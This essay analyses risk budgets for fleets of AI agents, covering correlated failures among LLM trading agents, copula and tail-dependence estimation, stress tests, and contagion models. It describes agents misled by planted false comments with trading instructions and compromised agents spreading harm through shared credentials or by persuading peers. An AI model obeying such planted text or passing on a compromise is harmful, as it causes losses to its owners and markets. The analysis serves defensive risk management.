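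Evidence from live markets is rarer. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,454 active agents, all on one model, that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' money for three weeks. On 1 March, 1,544 agents (45%) bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios grew from 30% to 47% over the three weeks, although the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token, leaving fewer to choose from. Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. That count is less striking given that the fleet made about 100 transactions in an average ten minutes.

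The software around a model can also make agents act alike. In a second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, agents saw a list of the three assets whose prices had risen most. They were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third-ranked asset, the last on the list, as the fourth-ranked one. Users' settings also mattered. One combination of trading style and frequency accounted for about 11% of positions but 62% of forced liquidations. Replacing the model could leave both common causes in place.

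Agents that act alike can make a market price more or less accurate, depending on the information they receive. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset and measured tracking error, the average distance between its price and its true value. Tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, tracking error rose to five to seven times its level with only random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% of orders did so when the comments were false, depending on the model.

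The false comments contained instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions. Each market also used only one language model, so it is unclear whether a mixture would have done better. Other evidence is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than human subjects did. None of the studies it reviews applies the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

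### The choice of baseline

The table converts the main correlations into effective numbers. The figure for Ross and colleagues follows from their estimate that diversification can't remove about half of a single model's variance.

| Source | Task | Models | Correlation | What ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Factual questions | Same | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Factual questions | Different | 0.40 | 2.2 |
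| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating quantities | Different | 0.64–0.67 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Spiro | Forecasting | Different | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Ross and colleagues | Trading | Different | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Retail and financial tasks | Same | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Retail and financial tasks | Different | 0.75–0.82 | 1.2–1.3 |

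What these figures show about the models depends on what unrelated models would have scored. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical of human forecasters. In that study, a model's error is its forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so some of the 0.77 comes from the questions rather than the models. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however little else they had in common.

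Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make this point more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, where monoculture means that models agree more than they would if they were independent. The simplest baseline assumes that each model has the same accuracy on every question, however hard the question is. Suppose every model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.64, even if the models have nothing else in common.

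When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed for question difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative. This result is inconclusive because they had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method classifies the affected questions as hard and finds no monoculture. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, using a varied set of models and questions, and checking whether the result holds under several baselines. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes giving more weight to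 joint failures on easy tasks, which difficulty can't readily explain.

The size of a risk budget doesn't depend on whether agents fail together because of task difficulty or monoculture. If a price alert misleads every model, the fleet loses money on the same day either way. The cause matters more when the operator chooses a remedy, since adding a second model can help with a fault that only the first one has, but not with a task that every model fails.

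Most of these tests give every agent the same task, which is a bigger problem for budgeting. Suppose the agents in a fleet share a task on only a fraction s of days, and on other days each gets an unrelated task from the same mix. If errors on a shared task have correlation ρ, the overall correlation is sρ. With ρ at 0.68 and a shared task one day in 20, the overall correlation is only 0.034, and ten agents are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones. The fifty purchasing agents, each with its own product line, could look nearly independent for weeks and still fail together when the price alert arrives.

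### Training models to fail on different inputs

Developers might be able to reduce the correlation during training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. This depends on why a model fails. If it fails because of randomness in training, running the training again can help. Under a suitable stability condition, the probability that all k models fail then falls exponentially with k.

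If the dataset contains nothing relevant to the input, reruns are likely to repeat the mistake. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group. A random dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing the group, and every model trained on it may then fail on that group. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that some increase in data is unavoidable in the worst case.

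Training each model on separate data would do more to reduce joint failures. If three models are trained on independent datasets and each fails on some input with probability 10%, all three fail on it with probability 0.1%. But the theory concerns programs that sort inputs into two classes. Independent data are also hard to find for large language models, because their developers all draw heavily on the public internet.

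### Average correlation and the worst days

The average correlation between agents, even if measured perfectly, does not determine how large a budget a fleet needs. For example, two fleets might each have 100 agents, with each agent losing 1 unit on 1% of days and every pair of agents having a correlation of 0.1. Both fleets would be equivalent to about nine independent agents by this measure, but they could still need different budgets.

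- In the fleet with a rare shock, every agent fails on about 0.1% of days. On all other days, each fails independently with probability 0.9%.
- In the fleet with frequent bad days, each agent fails independently with probability 10.9% on about 9.2% of days. On all other days, none fail.

| Fleet | Correlation between two agents | ES at 99% | ES at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare shock | 0.1 | 13.9 | 100 |
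| Frequent bad days | 0.1 | 16.5 | 19.9 |

The fleet with frequent bad days needs a slightly larger budget at the 99% level, but at the 99.9% level the fleet with the rare shock needs five times as much as the other. Data on pairs of agents can't distinguish the two fleets, because any two agents fail together equally often in both.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) reports a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, in which all 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A one-factor model like the one Vasicek used for loans, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, predicted 2.1%. Fitting every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for random pairs of models, but it fell steadily further short as Chen added more models. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%,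 but even 3% is above both predictions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar excess of shared errors among nine models used as judges. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independence predicts fewer than one.

The form of the task also affects how often all models fail together. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions twice. With multiple-choice options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Agents rarely get a short list of answers to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the agents in a fleet fail together.

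## Can the joint tail be estimated?

A budget stated in ES depends on how many agents fail on the fleet's worst days, and data on pairs of agents don't determine that number. An operator could try to estimate it from records of bad days, but the statistical methods for this need far more bad days than any fleet is likely to have had. The operator could also bound the number, assume a model of joint failures, or generate data on bad days by rerunning the agents in a simulated crisis.

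### Copulas and tail dependence

To separate dependence from the size of each agent's losses, replace each loss with its rank. Let F_i be the distribution function of L_i, and let U_i = F_i(L_i). If F_i is continuous, U_i is uniform between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.99 means that agent i is having one of its worst 1% of days. The copula is the joint distribution function of these ranks:

C(u_1, …, u_n) = P(U_1 ≤ u_1, …, U_n ≤ u_n).

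The copula and the separate distributions together determine the joint distribution.

For two agents, the upper tail-dependence coefficient is

λ_U = lim P(U_2 > u | U_1 > u) = lim (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u), as u approaches 1.

It is 1 for comonotone losses and 0 for independent ones, but correlation does not determine it in between. The Gaussian copula has the dependence of jointly normal variables. As *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* notes, its coefficient is zero, and this holds for any correlation below 1. The t copula comes from dividing both normal variables by the same random quantity, so that on some days both become extreme at once. The fewer its degrees of freedom ν, the more often this happens. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give its coefficient as

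λ_U = 2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ρ is the correlation and T has a Student's t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, this is 2 × P(T > 1.29), or about 0.25.

The table shows the chance that one agent passes a given level when the other does. The correlation is 0.5 in both copula columns.

| Level | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
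|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.023 | 0.26 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Gaussian column falls toward zero very slowly. At the 99.9% level, joint extremes are still 54 times as frequent as they would be under independence, so a coefficient of zero doesn't mean an operator can ignore them. The limit matters mainly when the operator has data at one level and needs an estimate at a more extreme one.

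When each agent either fails or doesn't, the losses have ties and more than one copula fits them. A simple substitute is the probability that one agent fails given that another has failed, which is about 50% in the earlier fleet of 100 agents with a 0.5% common shock.

### Counting joint extremes

The obvious estimator is J/k, which needs no model. Here k is the number of days on which the first agent's loss ranks above a high threshold, and J is the number of those days on which the second agent's loss does too.

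A record of 38,000 days, a little over a century, contains 38 days above the 99.9% level. If the true value is 0.25, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 38) = 0.07.

That is enough to tell the two copulas in the table apart, since the t copula should produce about 10 joint extremes in 38 and the Gaussian about 2. But an operator should also expect about 2 in 38 if the coefficient is 0.05, so the data can't show whether the dependence eventually disappears or persists at a low level.

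Lowering the threshold to 99% gives 380 days and a standard error of about 0.02. The Gaussian pair would then produce an estimate near 0.13, several standard errors above its true limit of zero. A lower threshold reduces variance but adds bias from days that aren't extreme enough. *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient* (2021) derives the threshold that minimises the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias. The formula depends on the true copula, so the user has to assume a form for the tail before estimating it.

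If a company runs 38,000 agent sessions in one day, those sessions all share whatever shocks that day brings. For estimating the joint tail, they are closer to a single observation than to a century of daily data.

Frahm and colleagues tested several estimators on 1,000 simulated samples of each size. The table gives the counting estimator's average result, with a rule that looks for a range of thresholds where the estimate is stable.

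| Observations per sample | Average estimate when the true value is 0 | Average estimate when the true value is 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With 250 observations, the estimator barely distinguishes no tail dependence from a lot of it. A different estimator did worse on the samples with no tail dependence. With 5,000 observations, it averaged 0.36 when the true value was zero, and its standard deviation was only 0.01, so its error was 34 times its standard deviation. Fitting a t copula worked very well when the data came from a t distribution, but on the samples with no tail dependence it gave about 0.17 at every sample size.

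Plotting the data may not reveal the problem either. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, which has a tail-dependence coefficient of zero, and 2,000 from a copula with a coefficient of 0.64. The two plots looked alike, and so did the estimates at every threshold. In another example, they fitted normal distributions to separate losses whose true distributions had heavier tails, and most signs of tail dependence vanished. They recommend always testing for tail dependence first, using ranks instead of fitted distributions, and applying several estimators.

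*Investigating Extreme Dependences*, however, found no reliable estimator of the tail-dependence coefficient at the time. It also warned against smoothing the data first, because the coefficient of a smooth estimated copula is automatically zero.

All these methods work with pairs of agents, and pairwise information doesn't determine how often most of a fleet fails at once. *Estimating probabilities of multivariate failure sets based on pairwise tail dependence coefficients* (2022) estimates joint failure probabilities from pairs, but any such method also needs a model of how larger groups fail together.

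### The Gaussian copula in credit

Banks faced the same shortage of data when they began to trade the joint risk of default. A collateralised debt obligation divides the losses on a pool of loans or bonds into layers. The senior layers lose money only if many borrowers default, so their value depends on the joint tail. Around 2000, David Li proposed linking the borrowers' default times with a Gaussian copula. A bank could infer each borrower's default probability from market prices and then needed only correlations, often a single one for the whole pool. With one common factor, the copula gives the same dependence that Vasicek had used for loans. Li's method became the market standard within a few years.

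Its weaknesses were already known. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) had shown that common beliefs about correlation hold for normal and similar distributions but fail for others. Frahm and colleagues wrote that the right dependence structure for such products was still debated. Traders found that no single correlation reproduced the prices of all the layers in a pool, so they used a different one for each layer.

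The Gaussian copula, which some journalists blamed for the collapse of mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008, was only part of the problem. Many of the assumptions about mortgage defaults came from years of rising house prices, and a t copula with the same default rates could also have gone badly wrong. But the Gaussian copula made it easy to put one number on joint defaults without much evidence about times when many loans default together. An operator who converts an average correlation into a risk budget for a fleet would similarly be setting the budget without much evidence about times when many agents fail together.

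### Bounds that need no joint data

An operator can avoid choosing a copula by calculating the best and worst results that any copula allows. Suppose 100 agents each lose 1 unit on 1% of days. The fleet's ES at the 99% level would be 1 if exactly one agent failed each day and 100 if all the agents failed on the same days, and the agents' separate records are consistent with both cases.

For ES, the upper bound is always the sum of the separate figures, so worst-case analysis again gives caps that add up to the budget. For VaR, the worst case isn't the comonotone one. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) restates the known result that the joint VaR of two losses is highest when, within the worst 1 − α of cases, one agent's largest losses coincide with the other's smallest.

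Suppose two agents each have a loss L with P(L > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. At the 99% level, each has a VaR of 10 and an ES of 20. If their losses rise and fall together, joint VaR is 20. In the arrangement that makes joint VaR highest, the smallest joint loss in the worst 1% of days occurs when both agents lose 10√2, so joint VaR is 28.3. Joint ES can be at most 40.

With more agents there is usually no such formula. The standard method is the rearrangement algorithm, which *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) credits to Puccetti and Rüschendorf and to Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf. It works as follows:

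1. Divide each agent's worst 1 − α of losses into equally likely values and write them in a column, one column per agent.
2. Reorder one column so that its largest value stands beside the smallest total of the other columns, its second largest beside the second smallest, and so on.
3. Repeat for the other columns until the smallest row total stops rising. That total approximates the worst joint VaR.

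For example, suppose three agents each lose 1, 2 or 3 on their worst days, with equal probability. If their losses move together, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, and VaR just inside the tail is 3. If the columns are instead arranged so that every row contains a 1, a 2 and a 3, every total is 6, so VaR doubles to 6, which is also the ES. The algorithm doesn't always find this arrangement. If all three columns start in the same order, reordering the first gives totals of 5, 6 and 7. Every column then satisfies the rule, so the algorithm can stop with a VaR of 5. *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015) criticises the original's tuning parameters and proposes a version that adapts them.

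These bounds are safe if the separate distributions are right, but they are wide. Extra information, such as knowing that one loss never exceeds another, can narrow them. For a fleet, most of the useful information would be about common causes.

### Factor models

A factor model supplies that information by assumption. Let each agent's loss be

L_i = bX + ε_i,

where X is a common factor and ε_i is the agent's own part, all independent. Suppose that for large x, P(X > x) is about x^(−ζ) and P(ε_i > x) is about c·x^(−ζ), so both have power-law tails with exponent ζ. An extreme loss then almost always has a single extreme cause. If the cause is X, both agents have extreme losses, and if it is ε_i, only one does. Hence

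λ_U = b^ζ / (b^ζ + c).

If X and ε_i have the same distribution and b = 1, the coefficient is 0.5. If their variance is finite, the correlation is also 0.5. At that correlation, the coefficient was 0 with the Gaussian copula and 0.25 with the t copula.

*Investigating Extreme Dependences* favours this approach because it requires only separate distributions, which are much easier to estimate than joint extremes. The difficulty is then in estimating the tail exponents, because the coefficient is sensitive to them. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, the coefficient is 0.20 if ζ = 2 and 0.06 if ζ = 4. It is 1 if the factor has a heavier tail than the agents' own losses and 0 if the factor has a lighter one. In *How often is the financial market going to collapse?*, Frahm (2018) found his estimates for the G-7 countries so sensitive to the tail exponent that he used scenarios instead.

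### Rerunning agents under a planted shock

Stress tests are another option. Unlike a bank regulator, an operator can run copies of an AI agent on the same tasks with and without a shock, such as a false price alert, a faulty update or an outage. The difference in losses is the effect of the shock. If half the copies fail under the shock, 10,000 runs are enough to estimate that share with a standard error of half a percentage point.

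Experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee describe, come close to this design. Language models played a trading game in which colours marked good and bad news. When the researchers swapped the colours but restated all the probabilities correctly, about a quarter of all decisions became outright errors, such as buying on bad news. A seemingly harmless change of display could therefore act as a common shock to every agent that reads it. Nagaraj and Lee propose further reruns with less time, conflicting information or a larger penalty for being wrong alone, to test whether agents defer to one another more under stress.

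Reruns can also distinguish causes that look the same in a fleet's records. Nagaraj and Lee point out that total losses alone aren't enough to tell whether agents failed from a hidden common cause, triggered one another's failures, or copied one another. In a test, the operator can cut the messages between randomly chosen agents and see whether the failures still coincide.

But planting a shock measures only the damage, not how often such shocks occur. In the earlier example of a very large fleet, each agent loses 100 in a shock, and the agents' own losses average 1. The fleet's ES per agent at the 99% level is 11 if the daily probability of a shock is 0.1%, 51 if it is 0.5%, and 101 if it is 1%. Even after 1,000 days without a shock, the daily probability could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of days.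 Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events", so the shock's probability is both the most important number and the hardest to estimate. They recommend assuming values and testing how much the answer depends on them.

It may be easier to work backwards and ask what it would take to break the model, as *Reverse sensitivity testing* (Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2018) does. If the fleet's budget is 26 per agent, the model breaks when shocks occur more than once every 400 days on average. The operator still can't estimate the frequency precisely, but it can now debate whether shocks are that frequent, and for some shocks the answer will be obvious.

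Changes to the model shorten the relevant record further. An operator that adopts a new version every three months has about 90 days of data on each. After 90 days without a shock, a daily probability of 3% is still plausible, so the operator can't rule out any of the figures above. Older records are still useful for estimating shocks from outside, such as supplier outages, but less useful for estimating faults in the model. Nagaraj and Lee would revalidate the whole fleet whenever the shared model changes.

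Tests also cover only the shocks that someone thought of. Mohammadi's ledger would have passed a test that combined a burst of orders with normal recovery rates. An operator can partly remedy this by inducing the failure itself instead of a shock that might cause it, for example by making a random half of the agents take wrong actions and measuring what the fleet loses. This shows how bad a shared failure would be whatever its cause, but it doesn't show which agents would fail or what they would do, both of which an attacker would choose.

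### When two risk estimates disagree

Nagaraj and Lee suggest a way to detect missing causes without naming them first. The operator calculates the fleet's risk twice. The bottom-up figure R combines every agent's details, including its permissions, dependencies and safeguards. The top-down figure uses only a few fleet-wide measures x, such as how often the agents deploy code, how much of the work runs on one model, and how long ago anyone reviewed it.

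Their Theorem 2.13 says that the best top-down estimate, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error, is the conditional expectation E[R | x]. The variance of R then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)].

The first term is what the fleet-wide measures explain, and the second is the residual. The two figures always agree if and only if the residual is zero, and x then contains everything relevant to R. The proof uses the fact that the error R − E[R | x] is uncorrelated with every function of x, so no other function of x gives a smaller error.

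In Nagaraj and Lee's example, R is a weighted sum of three measures plus noise with variance 0.09, and the measures explain 95% of the variance of R. When they add a hidden cause with a weight of 1.2, the residual variance rises to 1.53 and the explained share drops to 53%. They conclude that a persistent gap measures the missing channel and that agreement certifies the chosen measures.

A sudden gap between the top-down and bottom-up calculations is worth investigating, but the claim about agreement between them is too strong. If the bottom-up calculation leaves out a shared supplier, the two can match perfectly and both be wrong. The theorem is also about variance, and rare events add little to variance. Suppose a hidden cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring and adds 10 units. The explained share of variance drops only from 95% to 90%, but ES at the 99.9% level rises from about 4.6 (if everything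 else is normally distributed) to at least 10. There is a 37% chance that the hidden cause never appears in 1,000 observations, in which case the explained share doesn't drop at all.

A gap also doesn't show what is missing. Nagaraj and Lee propose comparing many fleets and adding a measure of how freely the agents can message one another. If this improves predictions for fleets outside the sample, communication is probably part of what is missing.

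### Checking the estimate afterwards

The operator will want to check any estimate against actual losses. This is easy for VaR because, at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on about 10 days in 1,000. ES is harder to check because it concerns how large those excesses are. Statisticians compare forecasts using scoring rules that a correct forecast minimises on average, as the true mean minimises squared error. VaR has such a rule, but Gneiting showed in 2011 that ES alone has none. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting later showed that one exists for VaR and ES together, in a paper listed in Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*.

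So ES is testable in principle, and the practical obstacle is again the shortage of bad days. The fleet of 100 agents with a 0.5% common shock has a true ES of 51.7. An operator that estimates ES from the worst 1% of days in a 250-day year would get roughly these results:

| Shocks in the year | Chance | Estimated ES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 3 |
| One | 36% | 42 |
| Two | 22% | 81 |
| Three or more | 13% | 100 |

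In over a quarter of years, a correct forecast would seem more than ten times too high, and managers would probably want to lower it. The VaR of 3 would easily pass its test, with about 1.7 excesses a year, whether the losses on those days were 4 or 100.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, consider this instability a weakness of ES. They call an estimator robust if a small change in the distribution of losses causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. Their example uses 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, with a VaR of $8.9 million and an ES of $9.3 million at the 99% level. By their formula, adding one loss of $20 million raises ES by about 12%, and adding one of $200 million roughly triples it. VaR changes by the same small amount in both cases.

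They prove that subadditivity and robustness conflict for all risk measures that are weighted averages of VaR at different levels, when the estimate comes directly from past data. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease towards the worst losses, and robust only if the weights are zero near the extremes. Weights that met both conditions would be zero everywhere. Leaving the very worst losses out of the average can make the measure robust, but it is then no longer subadditive.

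This is a serious problem if the extreme observation is a recording error. For a fleet, though, that observation may be the only evidence of a common shock, and an estimator that hardly responds to it misses the risk the budget is meant to limit. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) also finds that the ranking reverses once people optimise against the measure. Minimising VaR then tends to produce plans that are not robust, while minimising ES and similar measures generally produces robust ones. This is consistent with the earlier example of two agents, where an operator could lower VaR by making them fail together.

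Regulators have not settled on one measure. Wang notes in *Robustness issues on risk measures* that European insurance rules use VaR, the Swiss equivalent uses ES, and the latest Basel bank rules use both. *Robustness regions for measures of risk aggregation* shows that measures like ES are robust when the possible losses are suitably restricted, for example by a bound on their second moment. Hard caps on each agent restrict losses in this way by limiting what the fleet can lose. The caps stop a single observation from moving the estimate without limit, but the range from 3 to 100 in the table remains.

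## Does the harm of many agents add up?

Capping each agent's risk so that the caps sum to the shared budget keeps the fleet within that budget only if the agents' losses add, and they may not add when agents interact. If one agent leads others to do harm, or if its action matters only because others have also acted, estimates made for each agent alone can sum to far less than the fleet's risk, even if each estimate is correct.

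The obvious fix is to measure each agent's caused loss instead, which is all the harm that traces back to the agent, including harm from what other agents do as a result. If the caused losses sum to at least the fleet's loss, the fleet's ES can't exceed the sum of the ES values of the caused losses, which restores the bound. How well this works depends on how the agents affect one another.

### Agents that respond to one another

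The earlier model by Nagaraj and Lee, in which each agent passes on a share λ of its peers' average loss, has the equation

L_i = u_i + λ × (average loss of the other agents).

Here u_i is the loss that agent i would cause alone. To get the fleet's total, add up all n equations. Each loss L_j appears in n − 1 of the averages, each time divided by n − 1, so the averages sum to L. Therefore L = (u_1 + … + u_n) + λL, or

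L = (u_1 + … + u_n) / (1 − λ).

This is their Theorem 2.16. It gives the earlier doubling when λ is 0.5, and ten times the stand-alone total when λ is 0.9.

The repair works here because agent i's caused loss is u_i/(1 − λ), and these losses sum exactly to L. An operator that knows λ is 0.5 can keep the guarantee of summed caps by halving the stand-alone caps. Euler and crisis charges also still work, provided that the operator records each loss against the agent that started it, as in the earlier example of the corrupted database. The operator can use a ledger without knowing λ, since the ledger counts actions taken in response to other agents like any other actions.

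Theorem 2.18 covers agents that defer to one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, no two agents share a model, and their own losses are independent with a mean of 0.15. λ is 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.6 on the 3% of days with stress. In a very large fleet, the average loss is then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 on ordinary days and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 on stressed ones, so at the 95% level

ES = (3% × 0.375 + 2% × 0.167) / 5% = 0.292.

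The expected loss is only 0.173. Adding more agents or more models would not close the gap, because the agents already share no models. Reducing what agents share is therefore enough only if the operator also limits which agents respond to one another. Splitting the fleet into 16 groups that respond only to their own members cuts the gap from 0.119 to 0.023, and 64 groups cut it to 0.011. But this requires each group to face its own separate stress, and a market panic would hit them all. Caps are more reliable, because the bound holds on both stressed and unstressed days if the operator sets them for the stressed value of λ, which counts each agent's stand-alone loss 2.5 times.

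Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference a conjecture. They describe herding experiments by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Models told to maximise profit did start to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. This suggests that λ depends partly on what operators tell their agents, but nobody has yet measured λ under stress.

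### Faults that spread

Suppose that on 1% of days, an attacker compromises one randomly chosen agent in a fleet of 1,000. Each agent has links, such as shared credentials, to an average of c others, and the compromise crosses each link with probability q. Every agent it reaches loses 1 unit. The branching ratio β = cq is roughly the number of other agents that each compromised agent infects early in the spread.

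Theorem 2.7 says that the outcome changes abruptly at β = 1. Below that, an outbreak dies out after reaching 1/(1 − β) agents on average, however large the fleet. Above it, an outbreak can reach a fixed share S of the fleet. An agent escapes a large outbreak only if none of its links bring the compromise in. The number of links that would do so averages βS, and the chance of having none is e^(−βS), so

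S = 1 − e^(−βS).

At β = 2, S is about 80%. S is also the chance that an outbreak grows large, because one that starts at an agent with few links may die out. The table applies these large-fleet formulas to the example. Outbreaks occur on exactly 1% of days, so ES at the 99% level is the average number of agents an outbreak reaches.

| Branching ratio | Chance of a large outbreak | Agents reached in a large outbreak | ES at 99% |
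|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | – | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | – | 5 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 314 | about 100 |
| 1.6 | 64% | 642 | about 410 |
| 2 | 80% | 797 | about 635 |

Testing each agent alone would give it an ES of 0.001, for a total of 1. With caused losses at β = 2, each agent's figure is 0.635 and the total is 635, so the repair restores the bound and makes it exact. But each agent's figure now depends on the links among the other 999 agents. An owner who sees only one agent can't calculate that figure, so summed caps lose their advantage.

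Euler charges have a different problem, because the marginal rate at one fleet size can greatly underestimate the ES of a larger fleet. If the chance of a link between any two agents stays the same as the fleet grows, β grows too. Suppose β is 0.8 with 800 agents and 1.2 with 1,200. The marginal rate at 800 agents would predict an ES of about 15 for the larger fleet, but the true figure is about 120.

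Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing the fleet into m isolated segments limits an outbreak from a single starting point to a fraction S/m of the fleet. At β = 2, eight segments would reduce a large outbreak from 80% of the agents to 10%. But an attacker who gets into all eight segments at once can still reach 80%.

Their figure assumes that agents keep as many links as before, but all within their own segment. The result is much better if the operator instead cuts the links between segments of a randomly linked fleet. With three segments, agents lose two thirds of their links, β falls from 2 to 0.67, and the average outbreak reaches only 3 agents. Mixing three models evenly through the fleet would have the same effect if an exploit worked on only one of them. This is probably the best argument for reducing what agents share, since a modest change can bring the fleet below the threshold.

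Cutting technical links may not be enough, because a compromised agent can also ask another agent to do something harmful. Suppose each agent can message c′ others, and each of those complies with probability p. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one, so the ratio to watch is cq + c′p. In a fleet with cq = 0.8 and c′p = 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents, even though cq alone is below 1. If c′p alone is above 1, dividing the fleet into technical segments does not limit the outbreak.

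Adding the two ratios is the cautious choice because it assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can also pass on the technical compromise. If the agent can pass on only the message, the threshold depends on the larger ratio, and the fleet in the example stays safe. In either case, a ledger limits how much of the risk budget infected agents can use, but only for harm that has to pass through the ledger.

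### Harm that waits for a threshold

Thresholds cause problems even for the repair. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates bank runs with language models as the depositors. Fifteen depositors hold 15 units in total. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 each at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. Depositors who stay for all twelve rounds receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survives, and those who withdraw receive 1. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its cash and the maturity value of its assets no longer cover what it owes.

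With these figures, the first 1.125 units of withdrawals come out of cash and destroy no value. Each further unit forces the bank to sell 1.18 units of assets early, which destroys 0.33 units of value. The threshold is about 8.5 units of withdrawals. Beyond that, the bank fails and has to sell everything, and the total loss is 4.24 units. A depositor who withdraws alone does no harm, so the fifteen stand-alone losses sum to zero.

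Caused losses don't fix this. Suppose every depositor holds 1 unit. The ninth withdrawal makes the bank fail and destroys 1.96 units. But if twelve depositors withdraw, none of them makes a difference, because the bank would have failed with eleven, so their caused losses again sum to zero. The operator could instead count the most damage each depositor could do, which is 1.96. That restores the bound, but the total of 29 is about seven times the worst loss possible.

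Limiting the withdrawals works better than limiting the losses. If each depositor may take out at most 56% of its deposit, the total can't reach the threshold. A ledger could also prevent this by admitting 8 units of withdrawals and refusing the rest. Both methods require someone to know the threshold. Euler charges are of little use because the marginal loss stays at 0.33 per unit until the point of failure.

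In the experiment, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), with five runs for each of seven models. It failed every time with four of the models and never with one. Fu and colleagues then let depositors form coalitions whose members could withdraw only after giving notice. With these coalitions, the bank failed in 9 runs (26%), all with the two GPT models. When the bank asked for commitments without paying for them, it failed in 10 runs. When it paid for them, it failed in 16.

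Coalitions seem to have helped because once members have committed about 6.5 units, the other depositors hold too little to bring the bank down. On average, coalitions committed 6.35 units in the first round. In effect, the depositors agreed on a shared limit and imposed it on themselves.

Fu and colleagues chose parameters under which the bank could survive but might well fail, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real agents would cause a run. A safer bank, with higher returns and more cash, still failed in 17 of 20 trials, although by the same arithmetic it could have survived about 11.5 units of withdrawals.

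Two details of the design encouraged withdrawals. The prompt reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". Also, the depositors didn't choose directly each round but reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew the outcome at random. If all of them reported 7% every round, about 58% would withdraw within twelve rounds, enough to make the original bank fail. Depositors that favoured staying so strongly would normally stay if they chose directly. The random draws can't explain most of the failures, however, because without coalitions the reported probabilities rose towards 53%.

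The effect of the commitments themselves is also unclear, because coalition members received fresher information than other depositors. The experiment also can't show whether a mixture of models would have been safer, because one model played all the depositors in each run. The depositors would depend on one another through the bank whatever models they ran on.

### Losses with an infinite average

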